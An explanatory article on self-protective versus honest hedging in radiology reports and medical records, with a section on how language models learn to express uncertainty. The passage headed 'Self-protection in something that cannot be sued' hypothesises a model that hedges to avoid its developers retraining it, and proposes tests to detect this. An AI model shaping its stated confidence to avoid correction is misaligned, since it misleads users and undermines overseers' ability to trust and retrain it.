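# Liability-driven hedging in medical and legal writing and how language models express uncertainty

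## Honest and self-protective hedging

Hedging is the use of words that weaken a writer's commitment to a claim, such as "possibly", "may" or "cannot exclude". Doctors and lawyers sometimes hedge because they are unsure, and sometimes because a plain statement could be used against them in court. Large language models learn to write from human text that includes medical and legal documents. If those documents contain both kinds of hedging, a model could learn both.

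Suppose two radiologists each read a different patient's chest X-ray and write "cannot exclude pneumonia". One has found a faint shadow at the base of the left lung and puts the chance of infection at about one in four. The other sees clear lungs and thinks pneumonia very unlikely, but adds the phrase because a colleague was once sued over a missed finding. The doctor who ordered the X-rays cannot tell from the phrase which patient may need antibiotics, and a language model trained on the reports is given the same words for both cases. When the model later writes "cannot exclude", the phrase may reflect uncertainty about the answer, or it may only repeat the wording of people who were afraid of being sued.

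The radiologist who found the shadow wrote an honest hedge, which depends on how likely the claim is and how much an error would harm the reader. The colleague wrote a self-protective hedge, which is included because an error would expose the writer to blame, regardless of what the reader needs. *The rules of actionable reporting* (McCoubrie, 2026), a review of how to write radiology reports that other doctors can act on, uses "hedging" only for evasion and contrasts it with the proper expression of uncertainty. Linguists use "hedge" for both. Their usage suits the question about models better because it doesn't assume that anyone can tell the two apart by reading.

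### What the wording reveals

The linguist George Lakoff brought the term "hedge" into linguistics in the early 1970s for expressions that blur or sharpen the edges of a category, such as "sort of" in "a penguin is sort of a bird". Prince, Frader and Bosk (1982), in *On hedging in physician-physician discourse*, studied conversations among physicians in a pediatric intensive-care unit and divided hedges into approximators and shields. An approximator makes the content of a claim less precise, as "about" does in "about ten kilos". A shield weakens the speaker's commitment to a claim without changing its content. "I think" and "probably" are shields, and so is "her mother says", which attributes the claim to someone else.

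Approximators and shields differ in whether they change the claim. If a child's temperature is 39.2 degrees, "it is 39" is strictly false and "it is about 39" is true, so the approximator "about" has changed the claim. With the shield "I think", as in "I think it is 39", the claim stays the same, but the writer commits to it less. "Cannot exclude pneumonia" is an extreme shield, because it names a definite disease but commits the writer to almost nothing.

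*Hedged testimony*, a paper by the philosopher van Elswyk, proposes an account of how shields such as "probably" work. On this account, a bare statement signals that the speaker knows it to be true, and a shield replaces that signal with a weaker one. "Probably" commits the speaker only to the claim being probable on the evidence, and "it is possible that" commits the speaker to even less. Hedging survives because it helps both speaker and hearer. Without it, a speaker who had a fair idea but did not know would have to keep quiet or pretend to know, and the hearer would get either nothing or a false assurance.

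But a speaker can use the same wording for what Van Elswyk calls strategic hedging, which suits the speaker when a plainer statement would have been better for the hearer. It is very hard to detect because anyone who knows something also thinks it, so "I think" is still true. The radiologist with the clear X-ray hasn't lied either, since a chest X-ray rarely rules out pneumonia completely. But the reader isn't told that pneumonia is very unlikely, a stronger conclusion that the radiologist could have supported.

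The form of a hedge reveals a little about its purpose. Hyland (2005), in *Prudence, Precision, and Politeness*, separates hedges that serve accuracy from hedges that protect the writer. A scientist who writes "X may cause Y" is being accurate if the evidence goes no further. Phrases like "it seems that" or "the model implies" leave out the person who made the judgment, which limits the damage if the claim proves wrong. Hyland also finds hedges that show respect for readers by leaving them room to disagree, and concedes that it is often impossible to assign a particular hedge a single motive.

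A hedge that doesn't follow the evidence isn't necessarily self-protective, because it may be polite. Andow (2017), in *Intuition-Talk*, defends shields in philosophy as a mark of courtesy and intellectual humility. A junior doctor might soften a finding for a senior surgeon in the same spirit, without doubting it or fearing a lawsuit. Separating approximators, such as "sort of", from shields, such as "I suspect", doesn't help identify self-protective hedges. Critics of the division, whom Varttala (2001) reviews in *Hedging in Scientifically Oriented Discourse*, found that it holds up for isolated sentences but breaks down in real text, where an approximator can fend off criticism as well as a shield can.

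Software can find hedges fairly well. Kilicoglu and Bergler (2008), in *Recognizing speculative language in biomedical research articles*, built a dictionary of 190 cues and weighted the hedging cues from 1 to 5, with "may" and "might" at 5 and "could" at 3. Words of certainty such as "prove" and "clear" count as hedges only when negated, the same construction as in "cannot exclude". On articles about fruit flies, their program found about 85% of the speculative sentences, and about 85% of the sentences it flagged were speculative. The dictionary grades how strongly a sentence hedges but doesn't record why the writer hedged.

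Counts of hedges therefore need careful interpretation. Hyland found hedges almost three times as common in research articles as in university textbooks from the same disciplines. He thinks this is both because articles deal with open questions and because their writers face experts who may refute them. Working from older graphs, Andow estimates that shields in medical periodicals roughly doubled between 1930 and 1995, from around three to around six per hundred words, while academic language as a whole became slightly less hedged. The count gives no reason to favor the growth of malpractice suits over Andow's own explanation for the increase.

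Even a likely case of honest hedging is hard to prove by comparing texts. Shen and Tao (2021), in *Stance markers in English medical research articles and newspaper opinion columns*, attribute tentative wording in early COVID-19 papers to the lack of evidence at the time. This is plausible, but both sets of texts they compared were about COVID-19, so the comparison cannot show how medical authors would have written about a disease they understood better.

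### Disclaimers and referrals

Disclaimers and referrals are two other cautious devices that often appear with hedges. A disclaimer limits the speaker's role or responsibility, as in "I am not a doctor" or "don't hold me to this". Van Elswyk points out that such prefaces are not hedges. Someone who says "Don't hold me to this, but the bone is broken" asserts the fracture without qualification and tries only to escape the consequences of being wrong. A referral is advice to consult a professional, and it can accompany complete certainty, as in "this is a heart attack, call an ambulance".

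A chatbot may tell a user that it is not a doctor, that the user's ankle is probably sprained, and that the user should see a physiotherapist. Only "probably" indicates how strong the evidence is. A study that counted all three statements as a single category, such as "caution", could report an increase even if the model's expressions of doubt had not changed. It could also miss the cause of the increase, since a company can instruct its model to add disclaimers, while hedges may come directly from the model's training text.

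Referrals, like hedges, can be honest or self-protective. McCoubrie warns radiologists that advice to repeat a scan, take a biopsy or discuss the case at a meeting should not replace a decision they ought to make themselves. A cautious writer can also omit an awkward observation, and counting hedges will not reveal the omission. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025) distinguishes the explicit uncertainty in a report's wording from the implicit uncertainty that comes from what the radiologist left out.

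### How models learn, and how sure they are

In pretraining, the first of two broad stages of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection, the training corpus. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the piece that actually came next a little more probable. If radiology reports often follow "cannot" with "exclude", the model will tend to do so too. The adjustment does not directly depend on whether the radiologist was in doubt.

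Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. Developers show it examples of good answers, collect ratings of the answers it gives, and adjust it so that highly rated behavior becomes more common. This can make the model express more doubt if raters penalize confident mistakes, or less if they prefer an assured tone.

Internal confidence is an estimate of a model's certainty that does not rely on the model's own statements about it. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, measured it in two ways. On a multiple-choice question, they read off the probabilities the model assigned to the options A, B, C and D. They also asked the model the same question ten times and counted how often its answers agreed, so seven identical answers meant a confidence of 70%. Verbal confidence is the certainty a model expresses in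 words ("probably") or as a number ("73%").

A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. The usual way to measure calibration error is to group answers by confidence, find the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 45 are right, and 40 answers at 50%, of which 20 are right. The first group is right 75% of the time, a gap of 15 points, and the second has no gap. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15, or 0.09.

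Terranova and colleagues compared these signals in 23 small and medium-sized model variants and seven languages. On multiple-choice questions, the option probabilities were the best calibrated and the stated percentages the worst, with verbal hedges in between. Some stated confidences fell below 25% on questions with four options, where a random guess would be right 25% of the time. In open-ended answers, verbal hedges were slightly better calibrated than the average probability of the words in the answer. The models were thus poor at expressing their internal confidence in language. This complicates claims about self-protection, because a model that hedges when its internal confidence is high may be overcautious or may just express that confidence badly.

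Readers' interpretations are imprecise too, and a phrase like "cannot exclude" does not correspond to a single probability. When the same researchers asked people how sure a model seemed from its wording, English speakers gave ranges that averaged 23 percentage points wide.

Even perfect calibration would not settle when to hedge. A radiologist who correctly puts the chance of pneumonia at 4% still has to decide whether to mention it, and that depends on the consequences of mentioning it or leaving it out.

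### A rule for when to hedge

Let *p* be the probability that the patient has pneumonia. The radiologist can write "no pneumonia" or "cannot exclude pneumonia". Let *M* be the loss from wrongly writing "no pneumonia" and *H* the loss from hedging. Assume for now that when the radiologist hedges, somebody always follows up and finds the disease if it is there, so hedging never leads to the loss *M*.

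A flat denial does harm only if the disease is there, so its expected cost is *p* × *M*. Hedging costs *H* either way. The hedge is the cheaper choice when *H* is smaller than *p* × *M*, that is, when

*p* > *H* / *M*.

Hedging and wrong denials affect the patient and the author differently. For the patient, hedging may mean another scan, a course of unnecessary antibiotics or a week of worry. If that harm counts as 1 and a missed pneumonia as 10, the patient's threshold is 1/10, or 10%. These numbers are invented, and only their ratio matters. For the author, a wrong denial may mean a lawsuit, which can also count as 10 on the author's own scale. But hedging takes only a few more words and perhaps irritates a colleague, so *H* is 0.1 and the author's threshold is 0.1/10, or 1%.

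| Probability of pneumonia | Expected cost of a flat denial | Better for the patient (hedge costs 1) | Better for the author (hedge costs 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.05 | Deny | Deny |
| 4% | 0.4 | Deny | Hedge |
| 20% | 2 | Hedge | Hedge |

Hedges between 1% and 10% are self-protective because they serve the author and not the patient. Outside that band, the author's and patient's interests agree, so a radiologist who fears liability writes the same thing as one who cares only about the patient. The motive is hard to see in finished documents partly because it often makes no difference to the wording.

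The assumption that hedging removes the whole loss from a miss is generous. If it removes only a fraction *r*, the threshold becomes *H* / (*r* × *M*). This correction matters especially for the author, because McCoubrie, drawing on earlier work on malpractice, states that defensive hedging does not protect radiologists from liability. Suppose hedging removes a tenth of the legal cost. The author's threshold then rises from 1% to 10%, the same as the patient's, which removes the reason for self-protective hedging. Radiologists who still hedge this way presumably overestimate *r* or have never had reason to check it, since their wording depends on the protection they expect.

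Fear of blame can produce false confidence instead of false doubt when the people around the writer punish hedging. In a department that mocks indecision, the author's penalty for hedging might be 2, which puts the threshold for hedging at 20%. At a 15% probability of pneumonia, that author would write "no pneumonia", although hedging would have been better for the patient.

### Probability, danger and exposure

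A hedge is honest when its strength depends on how likely the claim is to be true and how much an error could harm the reader, and self-protective when its strength depends on how much blame the writer could face.

In medicine and law, the danger to the patient or client usually rises with the writer's exposure to liability, so the two are easy to confuse. If the condition were ten times as harmful to miss as pneumonia, the patient's *M* would rise from 10 to 100 and the patient's threshold would drop from 10% to 1%. A radiologist who cares only about the patient should then hedge at 2%. So a model that grows more cautious when a question turns from a cold to chest pain may be doing what the user needs, but its caution would look the same if it had absorbed the habits of doctors afraid of lawsuits over missed heart attacks.

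A test that separates honest from self-protective hedging has to change the speaker's exposure to liability while holding fixed how likely the claim is to be true and how much harm an error would do. A researcher could show radiologists the same images in two conditions, with the same treating doctor waiting for the answer in both. In one condition, the radiologist signs a report that goes into the medical record. In the other, the law bars any court from seeing the report. Extra hedging in the signed reports would be self-protective. The treating doctor has to stay the same because a report written for a teaching file, for example, would change the consequences of an error for the reader as well as the writer.

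The equivalent test for a language model uses two prompts that describe the same patient and symptoms and differ only in who will be held responsible for a mistake. Mentioning liability can suggest that the case is serious, and the model may then raise its estimate of the probability of disease, so an experimenter needs to check that the model's internal confidence stayed the same when its wording changed. The test also needs cases where an honest answer and a self-protective one would differ. If the probability of disease is 50%, any model would hedge under both prompts, so finding no difference would not show whether it hedges to protect itself.

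### Self-protection in something that cannot be sued

A language model has no license to lose and no assets for a court to take. The company that sells it does face lawsuits and may add warnings to the product to protect itself. Calling the model itself "self-protective" can still mean several things, some of them much stronger claims than others.

The most modest explanation is that the model copies wording. Van Elswyk separates the reason a phrase persists from a particular speaker's purpose in using it. Radiologists' fear of lawsuits may explain why "cannot exclude" is so common in the corpus, while the model may repeat the phrase with no purpose at all. It would then have taken over the radiologist's threshold of 1% without the legal risk that produced it. Copying can also be selective. If writers who faced lawsuits hedged more than writers who did not, a model could learn to hedge more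 whenever a prompt resembles their work. Such a model would pass the test with paired prompts, so passing does not rule out imitation.

If a model learns to hedge in response to blame, it would do so in post-training, where ratings take the place of lawsuits. Suppose raters deduct ten points for a confident mistake and a tenth of a point for a needless "possibly". If hedging avoids the larger penalty, training pushes the model to hedge whenever the chance of error is above 1%, by the same arithmetic as the radiologist's. This can happen even if the model has no concept of blame. To distinguish this from copying, researchers can compare the same model before and after post-training, or change the penalties and see whether the hedging changes too.

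The claim that a model has a self-protective motive is much stronger. It would mean that the model represents an error as something that would count against it, for example by leading its developers to retrain it, and hedges to avoid that outcome. The hedging would have to appear in unfamiliar situations, where the model had no wording to copy and the ratings included no similar case. It would also have to fade when the model learned that nobody would hold the error against it, while its confidence in the answer stayed the same. Habits learned from ratings might generalize far enough to produce the same behavior, so behavioral evidence may not be enough, and researchers would also want evidence from the model's internal workings.

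An unnecessary scan affects a patient with a 4% chance of pneumonia in the same way whatever caused the hedge. The cause matters to a developer who wants fewer such hedges, because it determines what to change. If the model copied the wording from its training text, the developer needs to change that text or train against the habit later. If the model learned to hedge in response to blame, the penalties need to change. A motive to avoid blame might remain after both kinds of change, and heavier penalties for needless hedging could teach the model to protect itself with confident answers instead.

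## How fear of lawsuits shapes medical records

A patient who sues a doctor for malpractice generally has to show four things: the doctor owed the patient a duty of care, the doctor's work fell below the standard of a competent colleague, this failure caused an injury, and the injury deserves compensation. Suppose a radiologist writes "no pneumonia" about an X-ray with a faint shadow on it, and the patient ends up in intensive care. The radiologist owed the patient a duty of care because they read the X-ray. The patient's lawyers have to persuade a court that a competent radiologist would have reported the shadow, and that the treating doctor would then have prescribed antibiotics in time.

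By then the radiologist has probably forgotten that X-ray, so both arguments depend heavily on the written report. Jonathan Mezrich, a Yale radiologist who is also a lawyer, describes the report in Radiology Business' *A radiologist's guide to minimizing the risk of medical malpractice claims* as a chance to record what the radiologist saw and thought, and whom the radiologist consulted. In Health Imaging's *5 tips to minimize malpractice risks in radiology*, he warns that verdicts depend on what the parties can prove, which may differ from what happened.

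Doctors can be sued over how they word a report. Berlin (2009), in *Pitfalls of the Vague Radiology Report*, explains that a court decides whether the report conveyed the result clearly enough to meet the professional standard. Berlin cites a 1992 Ohio case, *Reed v Weber*, for the rule that radiologists are liable for their own negligence even when the treating doctor was also negligent.

Radiologists have legal reasons both to hedge and to avoid hedging. If a radiologist writes "no pneumonia" and the patient has it, the report is clear evidence of a mistake, so "cannot exclude pneumonia" looks safer. But if the treating doctor reads the vaguer phrase and does nothing, the patient's lawyers can argue that the radiologist was wrong to be vague.

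### Defensive medicine

Defensive medicine is care that clinicians give or withhold mainly to reduce their risk of a lawsuit. Researchers distinguish assurance behavior, such as ordering a scan the patient doesn't need, from avoidance behavior, such as turning away patients with complicated conditions.

In May 2003, David Studdert and colleagues conducted the best-known survey, questioning Pennsylvania doctors in six specialties at high risk of malpractice claims: emergency medicine, general surgery, orthopedic surgery, neurosurgery, obstetrics and gynecology, and radiology. According to Newswise's *Defensive medicine widespread among physicians in specialties at high risk of lawsuits*, 824 doctors completed it, a response rate of 65%. Of these, 93% said they practiced defensive medicine and 92% reported assurance behavior. Among those who described their most recent defensive act, 43% had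 used clinically unnecessary imaging. In the previous three years, 42% had restricted their practice, such as by giving up trauma surgery.

Studdert's team chose these specialties for their high risk and surveyed doctors while the malpractice insurance market was unstable. Doctors who distrusted their insurance, or found the premiums a burden, reported more defensive practice. This suggests that defensive practice depends on how exposed a doctor feels, which can differ greatly from the actual risk. In 2002, American breast radiologists estimated their chance of being sued within five years at 41% on average, when the actual figure was about 8%.

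A survey of this kind can't show what the same doctors would have done if nobody could sue them. To find out, researchers need to compare similar patients who can and cannot sue. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber found such patients in the US Military Health System. Active-duty personnel cannot sue over treatment by military doctors on a base, but they can sue over treatment at a civilian hospital under contract with the military.

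Base hospitals differ from civilian ones in other ways, so Frakes and Gruber also looked at military families and retirees, who can sue in both places. Suppose active-duty patients cost 12% less on base than off it, and family members cost 7% less (invented numbers). The 7% reflects the general difference between the hospitals, and the remaining five points are the estimated effect of legal immunity. The researchers made a second comparison using the closure of base hospitals, which moved many active-duty patients to places where they could sue.

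NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) reports that inpatient care cost about 5% less for patients who could not sue. Diagnostic testing was 22% lower. The records covered nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013. The researchers found no sign that patients without the right to sue died or returned to hospital more often, though they don't consider this conclusive. The figures come from military medicine and may not carry over to civilian medicine, because military doctors are more often on salary and service members are healthier than most patients. The published version, *Defensive Medicine* (2019), calls the evidence for the 5% difference "suggestive".

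Tort reforms, such as caps on the damages a court can award, offer a weaker comparison because most leave patients free to sue. The results are inconsistent. *Association Between US Physician Malpractice Claims Rates and Hospital Admission Rates* mentions research in which imaging use differed between states with and without reform, and other research that found no difference in Medicare costs.

### Why the estimates run from 5% to 93%

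The Pennsylvania survey measured how many doctors practice defensive medicine, while the military study measured its effect on spending. If 93 in 100 doctors each order one needless scan a month, the survey result will be 93%, but the hospital's bills will hardly change.

The same data can produce both kinds of figure. In *Defensive medicine practices and attitudes toward malpractice among physicians in Jordan*, 84.4% of 211 doctors reported performing at least one unnecessary defensive act "sometimes" or more often. Yet their average score across ten behaviors was 2.1, where 1 means "never" and 2 means "rarely". Judging individual orders gives figures in between. *Internal Medicine Residents and the Practice of Defensive Medicine* cites earlier research that classed 28% of doctors' orders, but only 13% of costs, as at least partly defensive.

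| Source | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Studdert and colleagues, in Newswise | Doctors who say they practice defensively | 93% |
| Jordanian survey | Doctors who do so at least "sometimes" | 84.4% |
| Research cited in *Internal Medicine Residents* | Orders judged at least partly defensive | 28% of orders, 13% of costs |
| Frakes and Gruber, in NBER | Inpatient spending saved when patients cannot sue | About 5% |

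Habit also helps explain why the estimates differ. Doctors who work on a base may still practice as their teachers did, even when legal immunity removes the threat of a lawsuit. *Malpractice Liability and Defensive Medicine*, a national survey of neurosurgeons, found that 72% ordered imaging solely for defensive purposes, and it argues that such scans, including spinal MRI for back pain, gradually become standard care. *Defensive Medicine in Israel* refers to practices so ingrained that doctors are no longer conscious of their defensive purpose. The military comparison would miss these practices if doctors continued them for patients who could not sue, and a survey would miss them if doctors had stopped thinking of them as defensive. Surveys may also overstate defensive medicine, because doctors who want malpractice law changed have a reason to report that it distorts their work.

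Almost all of this research concerns tests, referrals and procedures. The Jordanian questions, for example, cover unnecessary screenings, consultations, hospital stays and prescriptions. But in a 2026 survey of emergency physicians in Türkiye, *Medical Malpractice Stress Syndrome, Malpractice-Related Anxiety, and Defensive Medicine Practices*, more than four-fifths said that malpractice concerns influenced how they kept records. Their answers don't show whether they wrote longer notes, documented every conversation or hedged more.

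The military hospitals would allow a direct test of wording. Radiologists on a base read scans of service members, who cannot sue, and of family members, who can. If liability affects their wording, reports on family members should contain more hedges than reports on service members of the same age with the same disease. Frakes and Gruber measured spending, testing and health outcomes, but did not count hedges in reports.

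Daniels and Marneffe (2023), in *Does patient behaviour drive physicians to practice defensive medicine?*, randomly assigned 85 Belgian specialists to watch videos of consultations in which the patient was either distrustful or neutral, while the medical facts stayed the same. The specialists then said what care they would give and how likely the patient was to sue. Researchers could repeat this experiment and also ask the doctors to write up the consultation, to see whether the threat of a lawsuit changes the wording.

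### Three cautious phrases

Most firsthand accounts of self-protective wording come from radiologists, who have complained about one another's reports for a century. Three of their phrases show that cautious wording can work in very different ways.

"Clinical correlation recommended" asks the treating doctor to interpret the images in light of the patient's symptoms and examination. Brady (2018), in *Radiology reporting*, describes a survey by Lee and Whitehead in which radiologists and other clinicians both gave the phrase roughly this meaning. But similar shares of both groups, 28% of the clinicians and 26% of the radiologists, thought it was meaningless, a hedge, or an attempt to shift responsibility to the clinician. These figures combine three different complaints, so they don't show how many radiologists see a legal motive in the phrase. Lee and Whitehead recommend dropping it. Doctors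 interpret images in context anyway, so the phrase often adds nothing, although it makes more sense when the radiologist knows little about the patient.

A radiologist writing in Diagnostic Imaging explains the appeal of "cannot exclude" with a case of possible mild diverticulitis, an inflammation of the bowel. A firm yes or no may lead to a bad peer review or a lawsuit if someone later disagrees, while "cannot rule out very mild diverticulitis" is "harder to pin down". Radiologists would still face peer review if patients could not sue, so some self-protective hedging may have little to do with courts. KevinMD's *'Normal' is one of the most powerful words a radiologist can use* (2016) calls such phrases partly honest and partly disingenuous. Clinicians already know that no scan excludes a disease with certainty, so the reminder mainly shifts legal responsibility back to them. Jha (2015),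 in *It's time for radiologists to stop hedging*, argues that imaging exists because clinicians are uncomfortable with uncertainty. On that view, a report that only repeats the uncertainty does little to help them.

Hedged wording can make a large difference for patients. *Improved Diagnostic Confidence Imparted by Radiologists in Radiology Reports After Educational Interventions* (Zafar, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) cites research by Rosenkrantz on how readers respond to reports of a cyst. The likelihood of follow-up imaging was 75% after "most likely a cyst, although tumor not excluded" and 2% after "benign cyst".

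Writing "no definite fracture" instead of "no fracture" rules out an obvious break but leaves room for a subtle one. Brady lists "no definite" with "no gross" and "no obvious" among phrases that make a report less certain and often less useful. Mirvis, in *Let's trim those overgrown hedges*, asks why anyone would pay a radiologist to find an obvious collapsed lung. Readers also disagree about how much doubt such wording conveys. Whitehead, Forbess and Lee (2013), in *Radiology Reports*, asked radiologists and other doctors 36 questions about report wording. The two groups differed on ten of them, which involved "probable", "no apparent" and even "normal".

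This testimony shows that some radiologists hedge to protect themselves. Mirvis even lists protection from legal action among the legitimate reasons to hedge, along with honesty about the limits of a scan. But people who publish columns about hedging are presumably more irritated by it than most, and we can't tell from their impressions how many hedges have a legal motive.

### How often doctors hedge

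In *Hedging their Mets*, Hanauer, Liu and colleagues (2012) searched 100,000 documents from the University of Michigan's health system for 341 hedge phrases. The documents came from the records of cancer and blood-disease patients who had died. About 98% of admission notes contained at least one hedge phrase, compared with 31% of ordinary nursing notes and 13% of nursing notes about procedures.

The researchers took most of their phrases from earlier studies of how people interpret medical language, and the list is very broad. "May", "possible" and "likely" appeared in the most documents, but the list also includes "positive", "several", "never" and "no evidence of". The program counted "may" even when a doctor was giving a patient permission to call back. These percentages are therefore much too high as estimates of hedging in the narrower sense of weakened commitment. A long document also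 has more chances to contain a phrase than a short one.

Comparisons between departments are more useful, and they don't fit a simple liability explanation. Neurosurgery, general surgery and orthopedic surgery were all on Studdert's list of high-risk specialties, yet only 69% to 71% of their documents contained a listed phrase, compared with 76% in dermatology, 83% in family medicine and 93% in psychiatry. Emergency medicine, another high-risk specialty, was near the top at 91%. If the risk of a lawsuit were the main influence on wording, surgeons should use these phrases at least as often as dermatologists. But surgeons write different kinds of documents and may more often describe what they have seen directly, so the comparison can't rule out a smaller effect of liability.

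In *Between Always and Never*, Callen, Dupont and colleagues (2020) searched for a narrower list of uncertainty terms in 642,569 radiology reports from a single academic hospital, written between 2011 and 2015. They searched only the impression, the short conclusion of each report. About a third of the impressions (33.8%) contained at least one term, most often "likely", "could" or "versus". The share was 55% in chest imaging, 54% in abdominal imaging and about 30% in general radiography.

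Individual radiologists ranged from 20% to 55%, and specialty did not fully explain the gap. They all worked at the same hospital under the same malpractice law, so the law alone can't explain it. Some radiologists might have feared lawsuits more than others, but Callen and colleagues did not measure fear, and the gap might also come from differences in temperament, training or patients.

To check their program, the researchers had two radiologists judge whether sampled reports expressed uncertainty or hedging. The program agreed with one radiologist on 91% of reports and with the other on 84%. Because the instructions grouped uncertainty with hedging, this agreement shows that the program can find cautious reports, but not that it can distinguish the two.

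### Other explanations for hedging

#### Real doubt

*Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* analyzed 1,473 chest X-ray reports and found that radiologists hedged 48.7% of their statements about pneumonia but only 1.2% of those about pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). In 854 of the 908 statements about pneumothorax, they denied it outright. A collapsed lung is also dangerous to miss, so the difference suggests that radiologists don't hedge mainly because a disease is dangerous to miss.

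The likely reason is that a pneumothorax often leaves a visible edge on an X-ray, while pneumonia can look like fluid or many other things. Doubt explains this pattern much better than danger or legal exposure does. Fear of liability could still make radiologists hedge more when they already have some doubt, and a comparison between diseases would not detect that. The comparison does show that radiologists will write definite statements about a dangerous condition when the image is clear.

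#### Missing clinical information

Radiologists often know little about the patient beyond what the ordering doctor typed into the request. In a study of more than 44,000 reports, hedging was more common when the request gave no meaningful reason for the scan, according to a preview on the radiology news site AuntMinnie of a conference talk by Pritesh Patel of the University of Chicago. The preview doesn't include the size of the difference. Doctors may also give vague reasons when the patient's illness is puzzling, in which case a better request would remove only part of the hedging.

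AuntMinnie's *Can LLMs fill the communication gap with referring clinicians?* reports on research published in August 2026, which found that doctors still often don't adequately explain why they are ordering a scan. A radiologist who doesn't know whether the patient has a fever has good reason to hedge about pneumonia. The hedge is honest, but a more complete order form could have prevented the doubt.

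#### Habit

Trainee radiologists learn stock phrases quickly. *The Radiology Report* (The Health Care Blog, 2016) recounts how a supervisor objected to a report that used "clinically correlate" three times in a row, when the writer of the post had been a trainee for six months. The post calls such phrases "tics". Mirvis finds that trainees memorize hedges and all seem to use the same wording. *Fuzzy precision*, in Applied Radiology, describes writing a lot while committing to nothing as a skill that radiologists acquire in training and perfect during their careers.

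Zafar and colleagues tested at a hospital in Karachi whether teaching could change the habit. They counted phrases expressing a degree of certainty, from "consistent with" down to "unlikely". Before any teaching, 40 reports contained 82 of these phrases, or about two per report. A month after a session on reporting style, 50 reports contained 47, or just under one each. A month after a second session in 2023, another 50 reports contained 57.

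Malpractice law did not change between the first two samples, so the drop suggests that many of the phrases were habits that radiologists could give up without much worry. But the evidence is weak because the samples were small, the mix of diseases and radiologists varied, and there was no comparison group without teaching. The count also doesn't show whether the more confident reports were correct.

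Mirvis expects much of the hedging to fade with experience. Callen and colleagues found no significant relationship between experience and the use of uncertainty terms among 20 of their busier radiologists, whose experience ranged from less than one year to 41 years. With so few radiologists, they could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction.

An individual radiologist may hedge out of habit rather than fear of lawsuits, but the habit may have begun with that fear. A trainee can copy "cannot exclude" from a supervisor who was afraid of being sued and never share the fear. The trainee's reports would then contain defensive wording that the trainee didn't intend as protection, and a language model's output could contain it in much the same way.

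Some of this hedging is older than modern malpractice pressure. Berlin quotes a complaint the radiologist Charles Enfield made in 1923, half a century before the American malpractice crisis of the 1970s, about reports that commit their author "to nothing except accurate vision and good description". Wording can also become clearer while legal risk stays high, as it did in breast imaging. Berlin credits the standard vocabulary that the American College of Radiology introduced for mammography reports with removing most of their ambiguity, even though missed breast cancer remained a common reason to sue. Berlin gives no counts from before and after, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

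#### Softening for readers

Doctors may also hedge out of consideration for the reader. Zafar and colleagues list softening the impact of a finding among the reasons for hedging. McCoubrie passes on advice to write "suggest" or "may consider" in most recommendations, so that the treating doctor, who knows the patient better, has room to decide.

Doctors' softening of their language for patients is a weak explanation for the hedging counted in older notes. Patients had a legal right to their records, but in 2012 Hanauer and colleagues still described clinical notes as documents that doctors wrote for one another, and worried that patients would be confused when hospitals put them online. By 2021 hospitals routinely put notes online, and Houston Methodist's *Charting Etiquette Tips and Scenarios* (2021) advised clinicians to use simple words, avoid abbreviations and read notes aloud to the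 patient. None of these tips calls for weaker claims, but a doctor who expects a frightened patient to read the note may well write "lesion, possibly benign" instead of "tumor". Researchers could measure how common this is by comparing notes from before and after online access, if they accounted for other changes in how doctors write notes.

### Does hedging protect the doctor?

McCoubrie's claim that defensive hedging does not protect radiologists rests on one article, Mezrich's *Hiding in the Hedges* (2019). Mezrich describes it as an overview of malpractice claims with tips for reducing risk, touching on hedging, apologies and the pace of work. It is expert advice from someone trained in both medicine and law. To show that hedging fails to protect radiologists, a study would have to compare hedged and plain reports on similar missed diseases and see which led to more lawsuits or larger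 payments.

Mezrich doesn't advise against every kind of self-protection. In the passage that Health Imaging quotes, Mezrich says that recommending appropriate follow-up "can be protective" because it puts the onus back on the treating doctor. This doesn't contradict McCoubrie, since recommending follow-up is a referral rather than a hedge. But it transfers responsibility in the same way that clinicians suspect "clinical correlation recommended" does.

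Berlin describes seven malpractice cases over delayed cancer diagnoses, all of which ended in settlements. In one, a radiologist described a shadow in the lung as "probably an artifact, but if indicated, a repeat view is suggested". Two years later the patient had a tumor there, and the case settled for $1 million. In another, a report on a patient with trouble swallowing mentioned only an "irregularity" of the stomach and a small hernia, and that case settled for $900,000. In all seven, the treating doctors said they would have acted much sooner if the report had been stronger.

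These cases show that a cautious report does not make a radiologist safe from lawsuits. They can't establish whether caution lowers the risk, because Berlin selected cases in which a patient had already sued, which excludes any in which a hedged report discouraged a suit. The treating doctors also had a reason to blame the wording, since lawyers and insurers held them jointly liable. A settlement doesn't separate payment for the vague wording from payment for the missed cancer.

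Berlin's analysis suggests that some hedges can help. Berlin criticizes phrases like "if clinically indicated" and "may be of benefit", but calls "carcinoma is possible" and "carcinoma should be considered" meaningful, and points out that none of the seven reports contained them. These two phrases are also hedges, since neither commits the radiologist to a diagnosis of cancer, but unlike the phrases Berlin criticizes, they tell the treating doctor what to worry about.

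Other findings suggest the same distinction. McCoubrie cites research in which treating doctors were more likely to follow absolute recommendations than conditional ones, so a tumor may be left to grow if the radiologist writes only "repeat if indicated". Rosenkrantz found that naming a tumor the radiologist thought unlikely made follow-up far more likely. A hedge that names the disease may therefore protect the radiologist because it prompts someone to look again. It also sends many healthy patients for unnecessary scans, which the radiologist doesn't pay for.

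Wording may not matter much in most lawsuits. In Radiology Business' *The top 7 ways radiologists can avoid medical malpractice claims*, a reviewer of claims against the teleradiology company vRad expected communication problems in a third to a half of cases but found them in fewer than 12%. Most of the others presumably involved a finding that the radiologist had missed, and radiologists rarely hedge about a tumor they haven't noticed. McCoubrie, however, describes failed communication as one of the more common causes of litigation in radiology. Both can be true if missed findings are much more common still, but vRad's claims may not be typical because its radiologists work remotely.

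vRad's medical chief, Ben Strong, tells Carey, in *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, that a claim is unlikely to reach trial if the radiologist found the problem, reported it clearly and told the clinician directly. This favors clear wording, but Strong's case combines it with a correct finding and a phone call, either of which might be doing most of the work.

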